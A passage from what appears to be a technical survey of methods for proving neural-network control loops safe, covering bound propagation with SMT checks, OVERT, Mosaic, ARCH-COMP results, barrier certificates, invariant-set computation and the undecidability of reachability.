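1. **Bound the network.** Take a region from the list and compute a range for each network output over that region, using the bound-propagation engine of α,β-CROWN.
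2. **Check the plant.** Use Z3 to check whether every step from the region, with any action in those ranges, ends inside the candidate. If so, the region is finished.
3. **Look for a failure.** Otherwise, check whether every such step ends outside the candidate. If so, the candidate is not inductive, and the algorithm stops.
4. **Split.** If neither holds, halve every side of the region and add the pieces to the list.

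When the list is empty, the finished regions and their ranges form a valid bridge.

The test problem is a maze in which a network moves an object by x' = x + 0.1a and y' = y + 0.1b. The candidate is the box 0.25 ≤ x ≤ 0.95, 0.55 ≤ y ≤ 0.95. If the network's outputs a and b can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the check fails on the whole box, because a step from x = 0.95 could reach 1.05. Halving both sides twice gives 16 pieces. The four in the middle pass whatever the network does, because a step changes x and y by at most 0.1 each, which is too little to leave the box from there.

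The other 12 pieces touch the edge, so the proof for them needs facts about the network. In the pieces on the right, x runs from 0.775 to 0.95, and the verifier would have to show that the network never moves right from any point in them. The network probably does move right from some of these points, since the goal lies between x = 0.8 and x = 0.9. If so, the algorithm has to keep splitting these pieces until it has separated the states where the network moves right from those too close to the edge.

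Splitting can go on forever if the candidate leaves no slack, as with |x| ≤ 1 in the one-variable loop. If the verifier's bound on u is even slightly too high, the piece that contains x = 1 fails the check no matter how small it gets.

The algorithm makes little use of counterexamples compared with the refinement loop of Cimatti and colleagues. A failed check triggers a split, but always at the midpoint, regardless of where Z3 found the violation. The algorithm also never runs the network on the state Z3 returns, although a single run could show that the candidate fails there.

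### Results on the maze

Zhou and Tripakis compared this method with Z3 on the undivided check, with a limit of one hour. They also tested a noisy version of the plant that multiplies each movement by an unknown factor c between 0.5 and 1. All the networks have two layers of ReLU neurons:

| Neurons | Z3 alone | Split check | Z3 alone, noisy plant | Split check, noisy plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
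| 2 × 32 | 52 s | 0.7 s | 40 s | 0.8 s |
| 2 × 48 | 410 s | 0.5 s | 3,002 s | 0.4 s |
| 2 × 56 | 1,204 s | 0.4 s | over 1 hour | 0.5 s |
| 2 × 64 | over 1 hour | 0.8 s | over 1 hour | 0.6 s |
| 2 × 256 | over 1 hour | 1.7 s | over 1 hour | 1.2 s |
| 2 × 1,024 | over 1 hour | 1.9 s | over 1 hour | 5.2 s |

Without noise, the plant is linear, so Z3's difficulty comes entirely from the network. The noisy plant contains the products c · a and c · b, but in the split check they appear in a formula with only a few variables. Incremental linearisation would suit such a formula well, though Zhou and Tripakis used only Z3.

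For the network with 2 × 128 neurons and no noise, the method found after 64 splits that the candidate invariant is not inductive. This does not mean the controller is unsafe, and NNV, a tool that computes reachable states step by step, proved it safe for 50 steps. For the networks with 2 × 40 and 2 × 512 neurons, NNV could not prove even 50 steps safe because of its approximation errors, while the invariant proved safety for runs of any length.

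### The cost of more state variables

The maze has only two state variables, and Zhou and Tripakis supplied the box-shaped candidate by hand. Halving every side of a box in d dimensions produces 2ᵈ pieces, which is 4 for the maze, 64 in six dimensions and 1,024 in ten. If the proof needs pieces with sides 1/32 as long as the candidate's, splitting everywhere produces 2⁵ᵈ pieces, which is about a thousand in two dimensions, a million in four and a billion in six.

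The algorithm does better than this because it splits only regions that fail. The hardest maze problem took 102 splits and 409 network queries. But the regions that fail tend to lie along the edge of the candidate, and the number of pieces needed to cover the edge also grows with dimension. Covering one side of a two-dimensional box takes 32 pieces of that size, while covering one face of a six-dimensional box takes 32⁵, or about 34 million.

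Splitting only the variable that matters most would reduce the number of pieces when few variables affect the outcome. Keeping the connection between state and action inside each piece would also help. Suppose a plant adds the action to the state, x' = x + a, and the network outputs a = −x for every x between −1 and 1. The next state is always 0, but constant bounds give −1 ≤ a ≤ 1, which allows any next state between −2 and 2. Proving |x'| ≤ 0.1 with constant bounds takes 20 pieces of width 0.1. A bridge that included the linear constraint a = −x would need no splitting.

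Bound propagation already produces linear bounds of this kind, which vary with the network's inputs, but the bridges of Zhou and Tripakis contain only constant ranges for the outputs.

### OVERT: linear bounds on the plant

The plant check also becomes difficult when the plant contains sines or many products. In *OVERT*, Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) replace the plant's nonlinear functions with piecewise-linear bounds and then check the plant and the network together. They considered the model checker of Cimatti and colleagues unsuitable because it would expand every ReLU into a choice between cases at the start.

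OVERT prepares the plant in three steps:

1. **Rewrite.** Break each equation into functions of one variable, joined by addition and subtraction. For example, sin(x² + y − log z) becomes a square, a logarithm and a sine, each with a new variable for its result.
2. **Remove products.** Replace x · y with exp(log x + log y). This requires positive factors, so OVERT first shifts and scales the variables.
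3. **Bound.** Enclose each curve between two chains of line segments, made of tangents and secants.

An optimiser places the ends of the segments to minimise the area between the bound and the curve. For secants, the slope of the curve at each intermediate point then equals the slope of the line through the two neighbouring points. For x², this makes the points equally spaced, and doubling the number of segments reduces the largest error to a quarter. OVERT also moves every bound slightly outwards to protect the proof from rounding errors.

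After these steps, the plant and a ReLU network both consist of linear pieces. OVERT chains copies of them over a fixed number of time steps and gives the result to the optimiser Gurobi, which can compute a range for every state variable or search directly for a violation.

The comparison used a pendulum and a cart with a rotating weight, with a limit of 12 hours. The pendulum's controller has two layers of 25 neurons, and the cart's has three:

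| Tool | Pendulum, 25 steps | Cart, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| dReal | over 12 hours | proved in 12,655 s |
| NNV | no proof after 483 s | over 12 hours |
| OVERT, computing ranges | proved in 99 s | proved in 232 s |
| OVERT, searching for a violation | proved in 77 s | proved in 79 s |

The figures for NNV are less certain, because Sidrane and colleagues had to add support for discrete time steps themselves. For a larger cart controller with three layers of 100 neurons, OVERT took more than 18 hours to compute the ranges but less than nine minutes to rule out a violation.

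For these plants, the running time depended much more on the choices from the network than on those from the plant equations. Sidrane and colleagues could therefore linearise the equations with enough segments to keep the relative error below 2%.

OVERT uses the tangents and secants of incremental linearisation but does not refine the abstraction on demand. The user chooses the number of segments in advance. If Gurobi finds a violation, the user can replay it on the real system, but if the violation is spurious, the algorithm does not add segments where it occurred. OVERT does not search for an invariant, so its proofs cover only the chosen number of steps.

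### Refining the plant and the network together

Two later methods improve on OVERT's treatment of the plant. One is *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025), which bounds a function of several variables with a lower and an upper value at each point of a grid, and joins these values with flat pieces. Like OVERT, its tool passes the plant and the network to an optimiser. It outperformed OVERT and the reachability tool CORA on the paper's benchmarks, but optimisers of this kind do not scale to large networks.

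In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues replace the optimiser with the methods of current network verifiers. Their algorithm, CLIPPER, puts the network and the plant into one graph and propagates linear bounds through the whole graph, which preserves the connection between state and action. It treats noise as additional inputs. CLIPPER and the work on branch and bound for general nonlinearities, which also covers general computational graphs, together remove much of the obstacle that Zhou and Tripakis met in 2023.

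CLIPPER first bounds each nonlinear function of the plant with one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound. For example, x² between 0 and 2, with grid points at 0, 1 and 2, has upper values 0, 1 and 4. For any chosen slope, the algorithm raises a line until it lies on or above all three values. A slope of 2 gives the line 2x, which equals 2 at x = 1, where the true value is 1. Splitting the grid at 1 allows a separate line on each side, x on the left and 3x − 2 on the right, and both are exact at x = 1.

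During the search, CLIPPER can make such a split in the plant or fix the phase of a neuron. It can thus refine the plant, which OVERT does not do, although it splits into cases instead of adding lemmas to a single formula. Akinwande and colleagues use it for a fixed number of steps. The same kind of query would be a one-step check if the horizon were one step, the candidate were the set of initial states, and everything outside the candidate were the unsafe set.

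### VerSAILLE: a bridge with a safety proof

An engineer who already understands the plant may be able to supply the bridge directly. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use existing proofs from control theory in this way. Their method, VerSAILLE, starts from a control envelope, which is a rule that states which actions are permitted in each state. It links the envelope to a network as follows:

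1. A person proves in a theorem prover that the plant stays safe forever under any controller that obeys the envelope. This proof includes an inductive invariant.
2. An existing procedure converts the envelope into a formula that relates the state to the permitted actions.
3. A network verifier checks that the network's action satisfies this formula in every state that satisfies the invariant.

If the last check succeeds, the closed loop with the network stays safe indefinitely. The formula serves as the bridge, but it comes from the plant and does not depend on any particular network, so only the third step needs repeating after the network is retrained. The plant can also follow differential equations in continuous time, as long as the controller acts often enough.

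The main example is adaptive cruise control. A car follows another that drives at constant speed, and the two must not collide. The invariant requires the distance p to be positive and at least v²/(2B), where v is the relative speed and B is the strongest possible braking. This is the distance the car needs to avoid a collision by braking fully. With B = 100, as in the experiments, a closing speed of 100 requires a distance of 50. The envelope always permits full braking, and permits other actions only if enough distance will remain at the next decision.

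The resulting property of the network is nonlinear because the plant is nonlinear. It contains squares of the speed and a product of distance and acceleration, so most network verifiers, which accept only linear properties, cannot check it directly.

### Mosaic: linear first, exact where necessary

Teuber and colleagues handle such properties with a second method, Mosaic, which combines linear approximation with exact reasoning:

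1. **Linearise.** Use a version of OVERT's bounds to add linear facts about every nonlinear condition. For speeds between 0 and 100, for example, p ≥ v²/200 certainly holds if p ≥ 50, and for speeds up to 50 it holds if p ≥ 12.5. The original condition also stays in the formula.
2. **Divide.** Split the property into regions of the input space, each with a list of unsafe outputs, so that the verifier analyses each input region only once.
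3. **Verify.** Pass the linear part of each query to the network verifier nnenum. If it finds a violation, extend it to the whole surrounding region in which no neuron changes phase.
4. **Filter.** Use Z3 to check whether that region contains a violation of the original nonlinear property. If not, discard the region as spurious and continue with the others.

The last step is feasible because the network computes a single linear function in each such region. In the one-variable loop, the controller is u = x for positive x, so checking whether x · u can exceed 1 reduces to checking whether x² can. The formula for Z3 contains no neurons and needs at most one variable per network input, so at most two for the cruise control. A ReLU network has finitely many such regions, so Mosaic always reaches the correct answer for polynomial properties, given enough time.

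Mosaic keeps the linear abstraction and the test for spurious counterexamples. Its test is stronger than replaying one run because it decides a whole region at once. But Mosaic removes a spurious region without deriving a new lemma from it, so a loose approximation can leave thousands of regions to filter one by one.

The cruise-control experiments show how the number of line segments affects this. The small network has two layers of 64 neurons and the large one has four:

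| Linear bounds | Small network | Large network | Large network, retrained | Spurious regions, large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 s | 228 s | 277 s | 5,658 |
| Coarsest | 47 s | 87 s | 124 s | 1,889 |
| Finer | 53 s | 300 s | 70 s | 5,604 |
| Finest | 92 s | 139 s | 102 s | 1,306 |

Coarse bounds helped on all three networks, but finer ones had mixed effects. Teuber and colleagues suspect this is because finer bounds create more queries and because their additional simplification of OVERT's bounds sometimes makes those bounds looser. Choosing the precision in advance was therefore unreliable, as it was for sigmoid networks.

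### A direct test of MathSAT

The original large network chose an unsafe action in about 3% of states. Teuber and colleagues retrained it with extra emphasis on the regions Mosaic found, and then proved it safe except at very small distances, where an emergency brake would have to take over.

They also gave the complete question about each version, with the network and the nonlinear property in one formula, to general solvers with a limit of 12 hours. They included MathSAT specifically because it uses incremental linearisation:

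| Solver | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| MathSAT | over 12 hours | over 12 hours |
| cvc5 | over 12 hours | over 12 hours |
| dReal | over 12 hours | over 12 hours |
| Z3 | no answer after 510 s | no answer after 1,793 s |
| Mosaic | unsafe, 87 s | safe, 124 s |

The test used only two formulas, but they combine a neural controller with nonlinear conditions, which the nuXmv experiments did not. The property contains few nonlinear terms, while the network has 256 ReLUs, so the network is the more likely cause of MathSAT's failure. This would be consistent with MathSAT's timeouts on collision-avoidance queries without products. The test also involved only a single check with a known invariant, whereas IC3 makes many queries.

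Tools that compute reachable states did not offer an alternative. Teuber and colleagues tried four of them on the original large network, covering 0.009% of the states that Mosaic covers. Only NNV proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to show that the system stays safe for 0.1 seconds.

### Collision avoidance and a Zeppelin

The largest networks in the study have 270 ReLUs and advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. Teuber and colleagues used a published envelope and invariant for this problem and considered only intruders in level flight. They checked eight networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and left out "clear of conflict" advisories.

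Dividing the property efficiently was essential. For one network, the logical structure alone allowed up to 39 trillion combinations of linear conditions, which Mosaic reduced to about 19,000 queries. Mosaic proved the networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" safe in about 20 minutes each. The proof for "do not climb" needed exact filtering to remove the spurious violations left by the linear bounds.

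The other six networks are unsafe. Mosaic took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours to list all their unsafe regions, which number from 5,259 for one network to 49,428 for another. In one case, the network reverses earlier advice to climb and advises the pilot to descend, which leads to a near collision six seconds later. When the intruder may also climb or descend, the two networks that passed the first test have counterexamples too.

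A Zeppelin controller shows why such checks are useful even after extensive simulation. In simulation, it steered the Zeppelin through random wind for 30,000 time steps without hitting an obstacle, but Mosaic found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of its input space. Only rare sequences of gusts lead to a crash, so the random simulation was very unlikely to produce one.

### Joining the two proofs

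When two tools each prove half of a theorem, combining the halves can introduce an error, for instance if the tools assume a different order of inputs. Daggitt and colleagues point out that Teuber and colleagues joined their two proofs by hand. Daggitt and colleagues' own system, Vehicle, translates a single specification of the network for both a network verifier and a theorem prover, and the theorem prover then checks the complete argument.

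For the car in the crosswind, the specification is again a bridge over inputs and outputs. The network reads the current and the previous position from a noisy sensor and outputs a change in sideways velocity. Whenever both readings are within 3.25 of the centre of the road, the sum

output + 2 · (current reading) − (previous reading)

must lie strictly between −1.25 and 1.25. The network thus has to steer roughly against the car's position and its latest sideways movement. This condition is linear, so an ordinary network verifier can check it. From it, Daggitt and colleagues proved in four different theorem provers that the car never leaves the road. They also proved unlimited safety for a medical device in continuous time. Both proofs required people to write the network's specification and construct the argument about the plant.

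## Where does the invariant come from if refinement does not find it?

The proofs that checked the network and the plant separately relied on people for the invariant. Zhou and Tripakis chose the box for the maze by hand, and Teuber and colleagues took their invariants from existing proofs in control theory. nuXmv, which searches for predicates automatically, proved no neural policy safe. Four other approaches can supply an invariant or make one easier to find:

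| Approach | Who proposes the candidate | Who checks it | What a failed check changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable sets | A tool that follows the loop step by step | The same tool, by comparing each new set with the earlier ones | The precision of the sets, if anything |
| Learned certificates | A training procedure | An SMT solver or network verifier | The certificate |
| Invariant-set computation | An algorithm that starts with all permitted states | The same algorithm, with bounds on each small region | The candidate, which loses the region |
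| Retraining | An engineer or a training procedure | A network verifier or model checker | The controller |

### Reachable sets that close on themselves

Reachability tools compute one set of possible states after another and usually stop after a fixed number of steps. But if a new set lies inside the union of the earlier ones, any step from a state in that union ends in the union too. If the union also contains no unsafe state, it is an inductive invariant.

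In the one-variable loop, this happens immediately. The initial states satisfy |x| ≤ 1/2, and the triangle relaxation bounds u between 0 and 1/2 there. The next state, x · u, is therefore within 1/4 of zero, which is inside the initial set. So |x| ≤ 1/2 is an invariant that nobody had to suggest, and it proves safety for runs of any length.

The sets are usually too large for this to work. Suppose each step rotates a point (x, y) by 45 degrees around the origin, and the tool describes every set as an upright box. The box with |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 1 turns into a diamond, and the smallest upright box around the diamond has sides about 1.41 times as long. After ten steps the box is 32 times its original width, although no point has moved further from the origin.

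Modern tools use more flexible shapes that track how the variables depend on each other, which slows the growth of the overestimate but does not stop it. Splitting the states also reduces the overestimate, but *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) notes that the need for splitting limits how far the method scales.

### Twelve systems with a time limit

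The annual ARCH competition compares tools for verifying systems with continuous dynamics, and one of its categories is for neural controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest results, in which four tools worked on 12 systems. Every task has a time limit, between 0.4 and 40 seconds of simulated time. Six of the tasks show the range:

| System | State variables | Hidden layers | Time limit | Result |
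|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s | Proved by all four tools |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s | Proved by three tools |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 3 s | Proved by three tools |
| Robot navigation | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | Proved by two tools |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s | Proved by two tools |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s | Unsolved |

Some of these tasks require the system to reach a goal as well as, or instead of, avoiding unsafe states. The quadrotor has the most state variables of the systems proved correct. The tool CORA took 33 seconds on it, while CROWN-Reach split the initial states into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour.

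In the docking task, a spacecraft approaches another and must keep its speed below a limit that depends on the distance between them. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to this nonlinear limit. But JuliaReach proved the same property after halving the range of initial velocities, so the form of the limit cannot be the only obstacle. CORA's reachable set grew out of control even though its simulations looked stable.

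Progress on these systems has slowed. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same 12 systems as the 2026 report. Sasaki and colleagues report that the four returning tools proved and refuted essentially the same instances in 2026 as in 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

None of the tasks requires checking whether later reachable sets fall inside earlier ones, and for some tasks this check would make little sense. In the cruise-control task, the car in front brakes steadily from a speed of 32, so after about 16 seconds the model would have it driving backwards. A proof covering unlimited time would first need a model that stays realistic for longer.

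### Working backwards from the unsafe states

A tool can also start with the unsafe states and compute which states could lead to them. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines this backward computation with a forward one. To prove that a system avoids unsafe states for 20 steps, the method might compute 15 steps forwards and five backwards. The proof succeeds if no forward set contains an unsafe state and the last forward set contains no state that could lead to an unsafe one within five steps.

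Each backward step requires bounds on the network and the plant before FABRIC has computed which states could lead to the target. FABRIC first computes these bounds over the whole operating range, which makes them loose. An optimiser then finds the smallest box that contains every state that could lead to the target under those bounds. FABRIC recomputes the bounds inside this box, which usually gives a smaller box, and repeats this up to ten times without needing a counterexample.

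Backward steps take more computation than forward ones, so Akinwande and colleagues used them for at most a quarter of the steps. They tested the method on three ARCH systems with four or six state variables, using networks half the size of the competition's, the same size, and twice the size. Combining backward and forward steps improved on forward analysis alone, but the guarantees still cover only a fixed number of steps.

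Backward analysis can also, in principle, prove safety for any number of steps. If the backward sets stop growing and contain no initial state, the states outside them form an inductive invariant. In the one-variable loop, the unsafe states are those with |x| > 1, and a step can reach them only from other unsafe states. The analysis therefore stops at once and leaves the invariant |x| ≤ 1.

With a safety limit of |x| ≤ 2, the same analysis never stops. The states that could become unsafe are those with |x| > 1.41 after one backward step, |x| > 1.19 after two and |x| > 1.09 after three. The bound approaches 1 without reaching it. A deliberately coarse approximation makes the analysis stop, whereas a more precise one would not. If the tool enlarges the last set to |x| > 0.9, only states with |x| > 0.95 can step into it, and the set already contains them, so it stops growing.

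### Training a certificate

The second approach replaces the search for a set with a search for a function. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, use barrier certificates, which assign a number B(s) to every state s. A barrier certificate has to satisfy three conditions:

1. B(s) ≤ 0 for every initial state.
2. B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state.
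3. B(s') ≤ (1 − λ) · B(s) for every step from s to s', where λ is a constant greater than 0 and at most 1.

If B(s) ≤ 0, the third condition ensures that B(s') ≤ 0 too, so B(s) ≤ 0 is an inductive invariant. In a neural barrier certificate, B is itself a network. A training procedure fits it to the three conditions on a finite sample of states, and a verifier then checks the conditions on all states. If the verifier finds a state where a condition fails, the procedure adds that state to the sample and resumes training.

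For the one-variable loop, suppose the first sample contains only positive numbers and training produces B(x) = x − 1/2. The verifier can return x = −2, which is unsafe although B(−2) = −2.5. With this point in the sample, training might next produce B(x) = x² − 1/4. This function satisfies the first two conditions. It also satisfies the third wherever the proof uses it, because a step from any state with |x| ≤ 1/2 ends within 1/4 of zero.

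The candidate proof fails at the counterexample x = −2, even though the loop never reaches that state, so the remedy is to change the candidate, not the model of the system. In abstraction refinement, counterexamples instead lead to a more accurate model.

IC3 similarly uses counterexamples to induction when it adds a clause to a frame. But an IC3 clause permanently excludes the bad state, while retraining a network to fix one state can violate a condition at another. The training loop is therefore not guaranteed to end, so Zhi and colleagues set a time limit.

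Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, argues that certificates may avoid the explosion in the number of abstract states because they do not require a finite abstraction. The difficulty is then finding the certificate. Marzari and colleagues add that learned certificates shift the work of verification without removing it. A query to check the third condition, for example, contains the controller once and the certificate network twice, at s and at s'.

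Zhi and colleagues tested their tool, UniQQ, on four classic control problems with noisy sensors. Using k-inductive versions of the conditions, which are easier to satisfy because they consider several steps together, reduced the verification overhead by 25% on average.

If the tool cannot prove that the system is always safe, it looks for a certificate, a function B that limits the probability of failure. B is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not increase on average from one step to the next. A run that starts in a state s with B(s) = 0.05 then has at most a 5% chance of ever becoming unsafe, since a higher chance would push the average of B above 0.05. Guiding the training with simulations made such bounds up to 47.5% tighter than ordinary training did.

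### Computing an invariant set directly

An algorithm can also start with every permitted state and remove those that might leave. Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, do this for systems in which a network models all or part of the plant and the action is still open. A set is controlled invariant if every state in it has some action that keeps the next state in the set. Their algorithm works as follows:

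1. **Start.** Take the whole permitted region as the candidate.
2. **Test.** For each box in the candidate, look for one action that keeps every state in the box inside the candidate.
3. **Split or remove.** If the search finds no such action, halve the box and test both parts. Remove a box that fails once it is below a minimum size.
4. **Repeat.** Go through the remaining boxes again until a round removes nothing.

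The second step has infinitely many actions to try. Ye and colleagues bound the next state by linear functions of the action, so the answer can change only when one of these bounds crosses the edge of a box. This divides the actions into finitely many regions, and testing one action from each is enough. The algorithm always ends because there are finitely many boxes above the minimum size, but it may end with an empty set.

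For a fixed neural controller, the test would be simpler, because the network determines the action. The one-variable loop with the limit |x| ≤ 2 shows how this could work. The previous attempt to prove this limit failed because |x| ≤ 2 is not inductive. Let the boxes have a width of 1/2:

- From 3/2 ≤ x ≤ 2, the next state lies between 9/4 and 4, so the algorithm removes the box.
- From 1 ≤ x ≤ 3/2, the next state lies between 1 and 9/4, which may exceed 2, so it removes this box too.
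- From 1/2 ≤ x ≤ 1, the next state lies between 1/4 and 1, so the box stays.
- From 0 ≤ x ≤ 1/2, the next state lies between 0 and 1/4, so the box stays.

The negative side is symmetric, so the first round leaves |x| ≤ 1 and the second removes nothing. The algorithm has found the stronger condition needed for the proof without using predicates or a false trace.

This works well with few state variables. Both examples from Ye and colleagues have two. In the first, a network with hidden layers of eight and four neurons imitates a car that has to stay in its lane. With steering limited to 5 degrees, the algorithm took 0.35 seconds at a resolution of 32 intervals per side and 3.81 seconds at 1,024. In the second, a network with three layers of 256 tanh neurons represents a vehicle in a turbulent flow. The algorithm took 80 seconds at 1,024 intervals per side and 34 minutes at 4,096.

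More state variables would cause the same difficulty as in Zhou and Tripakis's method, because this algorithm also needs small boxes along the edge of the invariant set.

The companion algorithm finds states outside every controlled invariant set. From such a state, no controller can keep the system within the permitted region forever, so if an initial state is among them, retraining the controller cannot help. This conclusion depends on how closely the network that models the plant matches the real plant.

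### Changing the controller

If the invariant is hard to find because the controller behaves erratically, it may be easier to train another controller. Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, did this for a version of the docking problem. They used k-induction to prove progress rather than safety, specifically that after some number of steps k, either the spacecraft's distance from its target or its speed has decreased by at least a fixed amount. Since speed cannot fall below zero, the spacecraft cannot keep moving away forever.

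Verification of the original network, which had two layers of 256 tanh neurons, was slow and failed in many regions. The verifier Marabou found counterexamples for every k tested. In one, the spacecraft started less than a metre from its target, moved steadily away and turned around only after many steps. The property was false for this controller, so the size of the network was only part of the problem.

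Mandal and colleagues made several changes before training again:

- They reduced each layer to 20 neurons and replaced tanh with ReLU, which Marabou supports.
- They rewarded the network for reducing the same measure of distance that the proof uses.
- They stopped giving the network its own speed and the speed limit as separate inputs.
- They started training runs within 5 metres of the target instead of 150.

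The new controller flew almost straight to the target. Marabou proved the property for positions up to 25 metres away along each axis and speeds up to 0.2 metres per second along each axis. The proof used 71 regions, with k between 1 and 12. Half the regions took less than two seconds each, but the slowest took 72 minutes. The proof does not show that the spacecraft docks, because that requires a second property, which the researchers left to future work.

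They had more success with certificates on the same problem. They trained the controller and a certificate together, so a counterexample could change both. The certificate's value must fall by at least a fixed amount ε at every step until the spacecraft reaches its goal, and must be high in unsafe states. If the value starts at no more than β and can never be less than γ, the spacecraft arrives within (β − γ)/ε steps and stays safe on the way. This guarantee covers the whole approach without a time limit chosen in advance, but not what happens after arrival.

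Mandal and colleagues tried an abstraction of the same system, but it failed. They divided the states into cells and built a graph of which cells the spacecraft could move between. To prove that it docks, they had to rule out every cycle in this graph, but new and longer cycles kept appearing as they divided the cells further. A safety proof could ignore cycles that stay away from unsafe cells, so this failure is weaker evidence against using abstraction to prove safety than against using it to prove progress.

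Trainify, a framework by Jin and colleagues, trains a network on abstract states. It avoids part of this problem because its abstraction introduces errors about the plant but not the network. On six classic control problems, its controllers achieved rewards and robustness comparable to those of conventionally trained controllers.

The ARCH competition shows how much training can affect verification even when the size of the network stays the same. Its navigation task includes two controllers, each with two layers of 64 neurons. The first comes from standard reinforcement learning, and the second from training that updates the weights using whole sets of nearby states instead of single states. CORA verified the first in 412 seconds and the second in 2.3 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 135 and 22 seconds, and JuliaReach could verify only the second.

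### How large the unlimited proofs are

The results with the strongest guarantees involve few state variables. Reachability tools can handle 12 state variables, but only for five seconds. Ye and colleagues' invariant sets hold forever, but only for systems with two state variables. The maze proofs, which also have no time limit, had two state variables as well, although the networks had up to 2,048 neurons. The number of state variables therefore seems to limit such proofs more than the number of neurons does, at least for methods that divide the state space into boxes.

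The docking certificate is the best evidence that learned certificates can scale further. It covers four state variables, as many as the docking task that no ARCH tool could solve over a 40-second horizon. But the two results concern different controllers, and Mandal and colleagues could change theirs until the proof worked. They also divided the state space into equal parts to keep the Marabou queries manageable, so the number of state variables still affects how much computation the check needs.

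If retraining an existing controller is not allowed, the remaining options are closed reachable sets, a barrier certificate or a directly computed invariant set. All three can in principle prove safety over unlimited time. A barrier certificate is probably the most promising for more than a few state variables, because its size does not have to grow with the number of boxes.

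## Which limits would a faster solver not remove?

A faster solver would have helped in most of the experiments so far, including nuXmv's runs on neural policies and MathSAT's timeouts on the cruise control. Some of the limits it would not remove apply to every method of proving a closed loop safe, either because no algorithm can decide the question or because the formula does not describe the system that actually runs. Others apply only to methods that reason with linear inequalities.

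### A network that runs a program

Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that no algorithm can decide, for every loop with a ReLU controller, whether the loop ever reaches a given set of states. This remains true even if the plant only copies the controller's output into the state, x' = u, and the loop starts from a single state. A network with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and integer weights is enough for the result to hold.

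The proof turns a program into a network. A two-counter machine is a program with numbered lines and two counters, c₀ and c₁, which hold whole numbers from 0 upwards. It has four kinds of instruction:

- Add 1 to a counter.
- Subtract 1 from a counter, unless it is already 0.
- Jump to a given line if a counter is 0, and otherwise continue with the next line.
- Stop.

No algorithm can decide for every two-counter machine whether it ever stops. The closed loop's state consists of the machine's current line number p and its two counters, and each step executes one instruction.

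Suppose line 2 subtracts 1 from c₀. The network first has to detect whether p is 2, and a few ReLUs can do this:

h = ReLU(p − 1) and a = ReLU(h − 2·ReLU(h − 1)).

For p = 2, h is 1 and a is 1. For any other whole number p ≥ 0, a is 0. The instruction itself is then

c₀' = ReLU(c₀ − a) and p' = p + a.

On line 2, this lowers the counter by 1 and moves to line 3. The ReLU keeps a counter of 0 at 0. On any other line, this changes nothing. A jump needs one more neuron, b = ReLU(a − c₀), which is 1 only if the program is on line 2 and the counter is 0. To jump from line 2 to line 7 when the counter is 0, the network computes p' = p + a + 4b.

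The network contains one such block for every line except the last, which is the stop instruction. All blocks run in parallel, but only the block for the current line changes the state. For example, in a five-line program with state p = 2, c₀ = 5, c₁ = 1, one block returns (3, 4, 1) and the other three return (2, 5, 1). The output layer adds the four results and subtracts the input three times, which leaves (3, 4, 1).

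The loop therefore reaches the last line if and only if the program stops. If we declare that line unsafe, no algorithm can decide whether every such loop is safe, because it could then also decide whether any program stops, which is impossible. A network with a single hidden layer is enough if it takes seven steps of the loop for each instruction and stores intermediate results in the state, but the number of inputs then grows with the program.

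### Searching for violations and for proofs

Finding violations is easier than proving safety. If a loop is unsafe, some run reaches a violation in finitely many steps. When the plant is linear, or switches between finitely many linear modes, an algorithm can decide whether a violation is possible within k steps. Trying k = 0, 1, 2 and so on will therefore eventually find a violation if one exists. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this for a somewhat larger class of plants, and call the problem semi-decidable because the search is guaranteed to stop only if the loop is unsafe. The same strategy works for polynomial plants if the solver is exact.

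No sound method can prove every safe loop safe, however long it runs. If one could, we could run it alongside the search for violations, and one of the two would always finish, which would decide an undecidable problem. Counterexample-guided refinement may find every real violation and still refine forever on a safe system.

The same argument shows that some safe loops have no inductive invariant in linear real arithmetic that proves their safety. For a ReLU controller and a linear plant, an algorithm can decide whether a given formula of linear real arithmetic is such an invariant, so it could list all the formulas and test them one by one. If every safe loop had one, this search would eventually prove every safe loop safe, which contradicts the theorem. By the same reasoning, some safe loops have no invariant expressible with polynomials that proves their safety, so a better search for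 predicates or certificates of these kinds would not help verify them.

### Why the theorem does not explain the failures

Reachability can be undecidable even without a neural controller. It is undecidable for linear hybrid automata, which switch between simple linear modes, and for transition systems with linear updates, which include two-counter machines. Verification tools still do well on many linear systems, as IC3 with implicit abstraction did on most of the C programs.

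Schilling and other colleagues showed in earlier work that controllers made of decision trees can also simulate counter machines, yet nuXmv was competitive on tree policies. The 27 neural policies that it did not prove safe have finitely many states, so the theorem does not apply to them. MathSAT's timeouts on the cruise control occurred on a single check of a polynomial property, which is also decidable.

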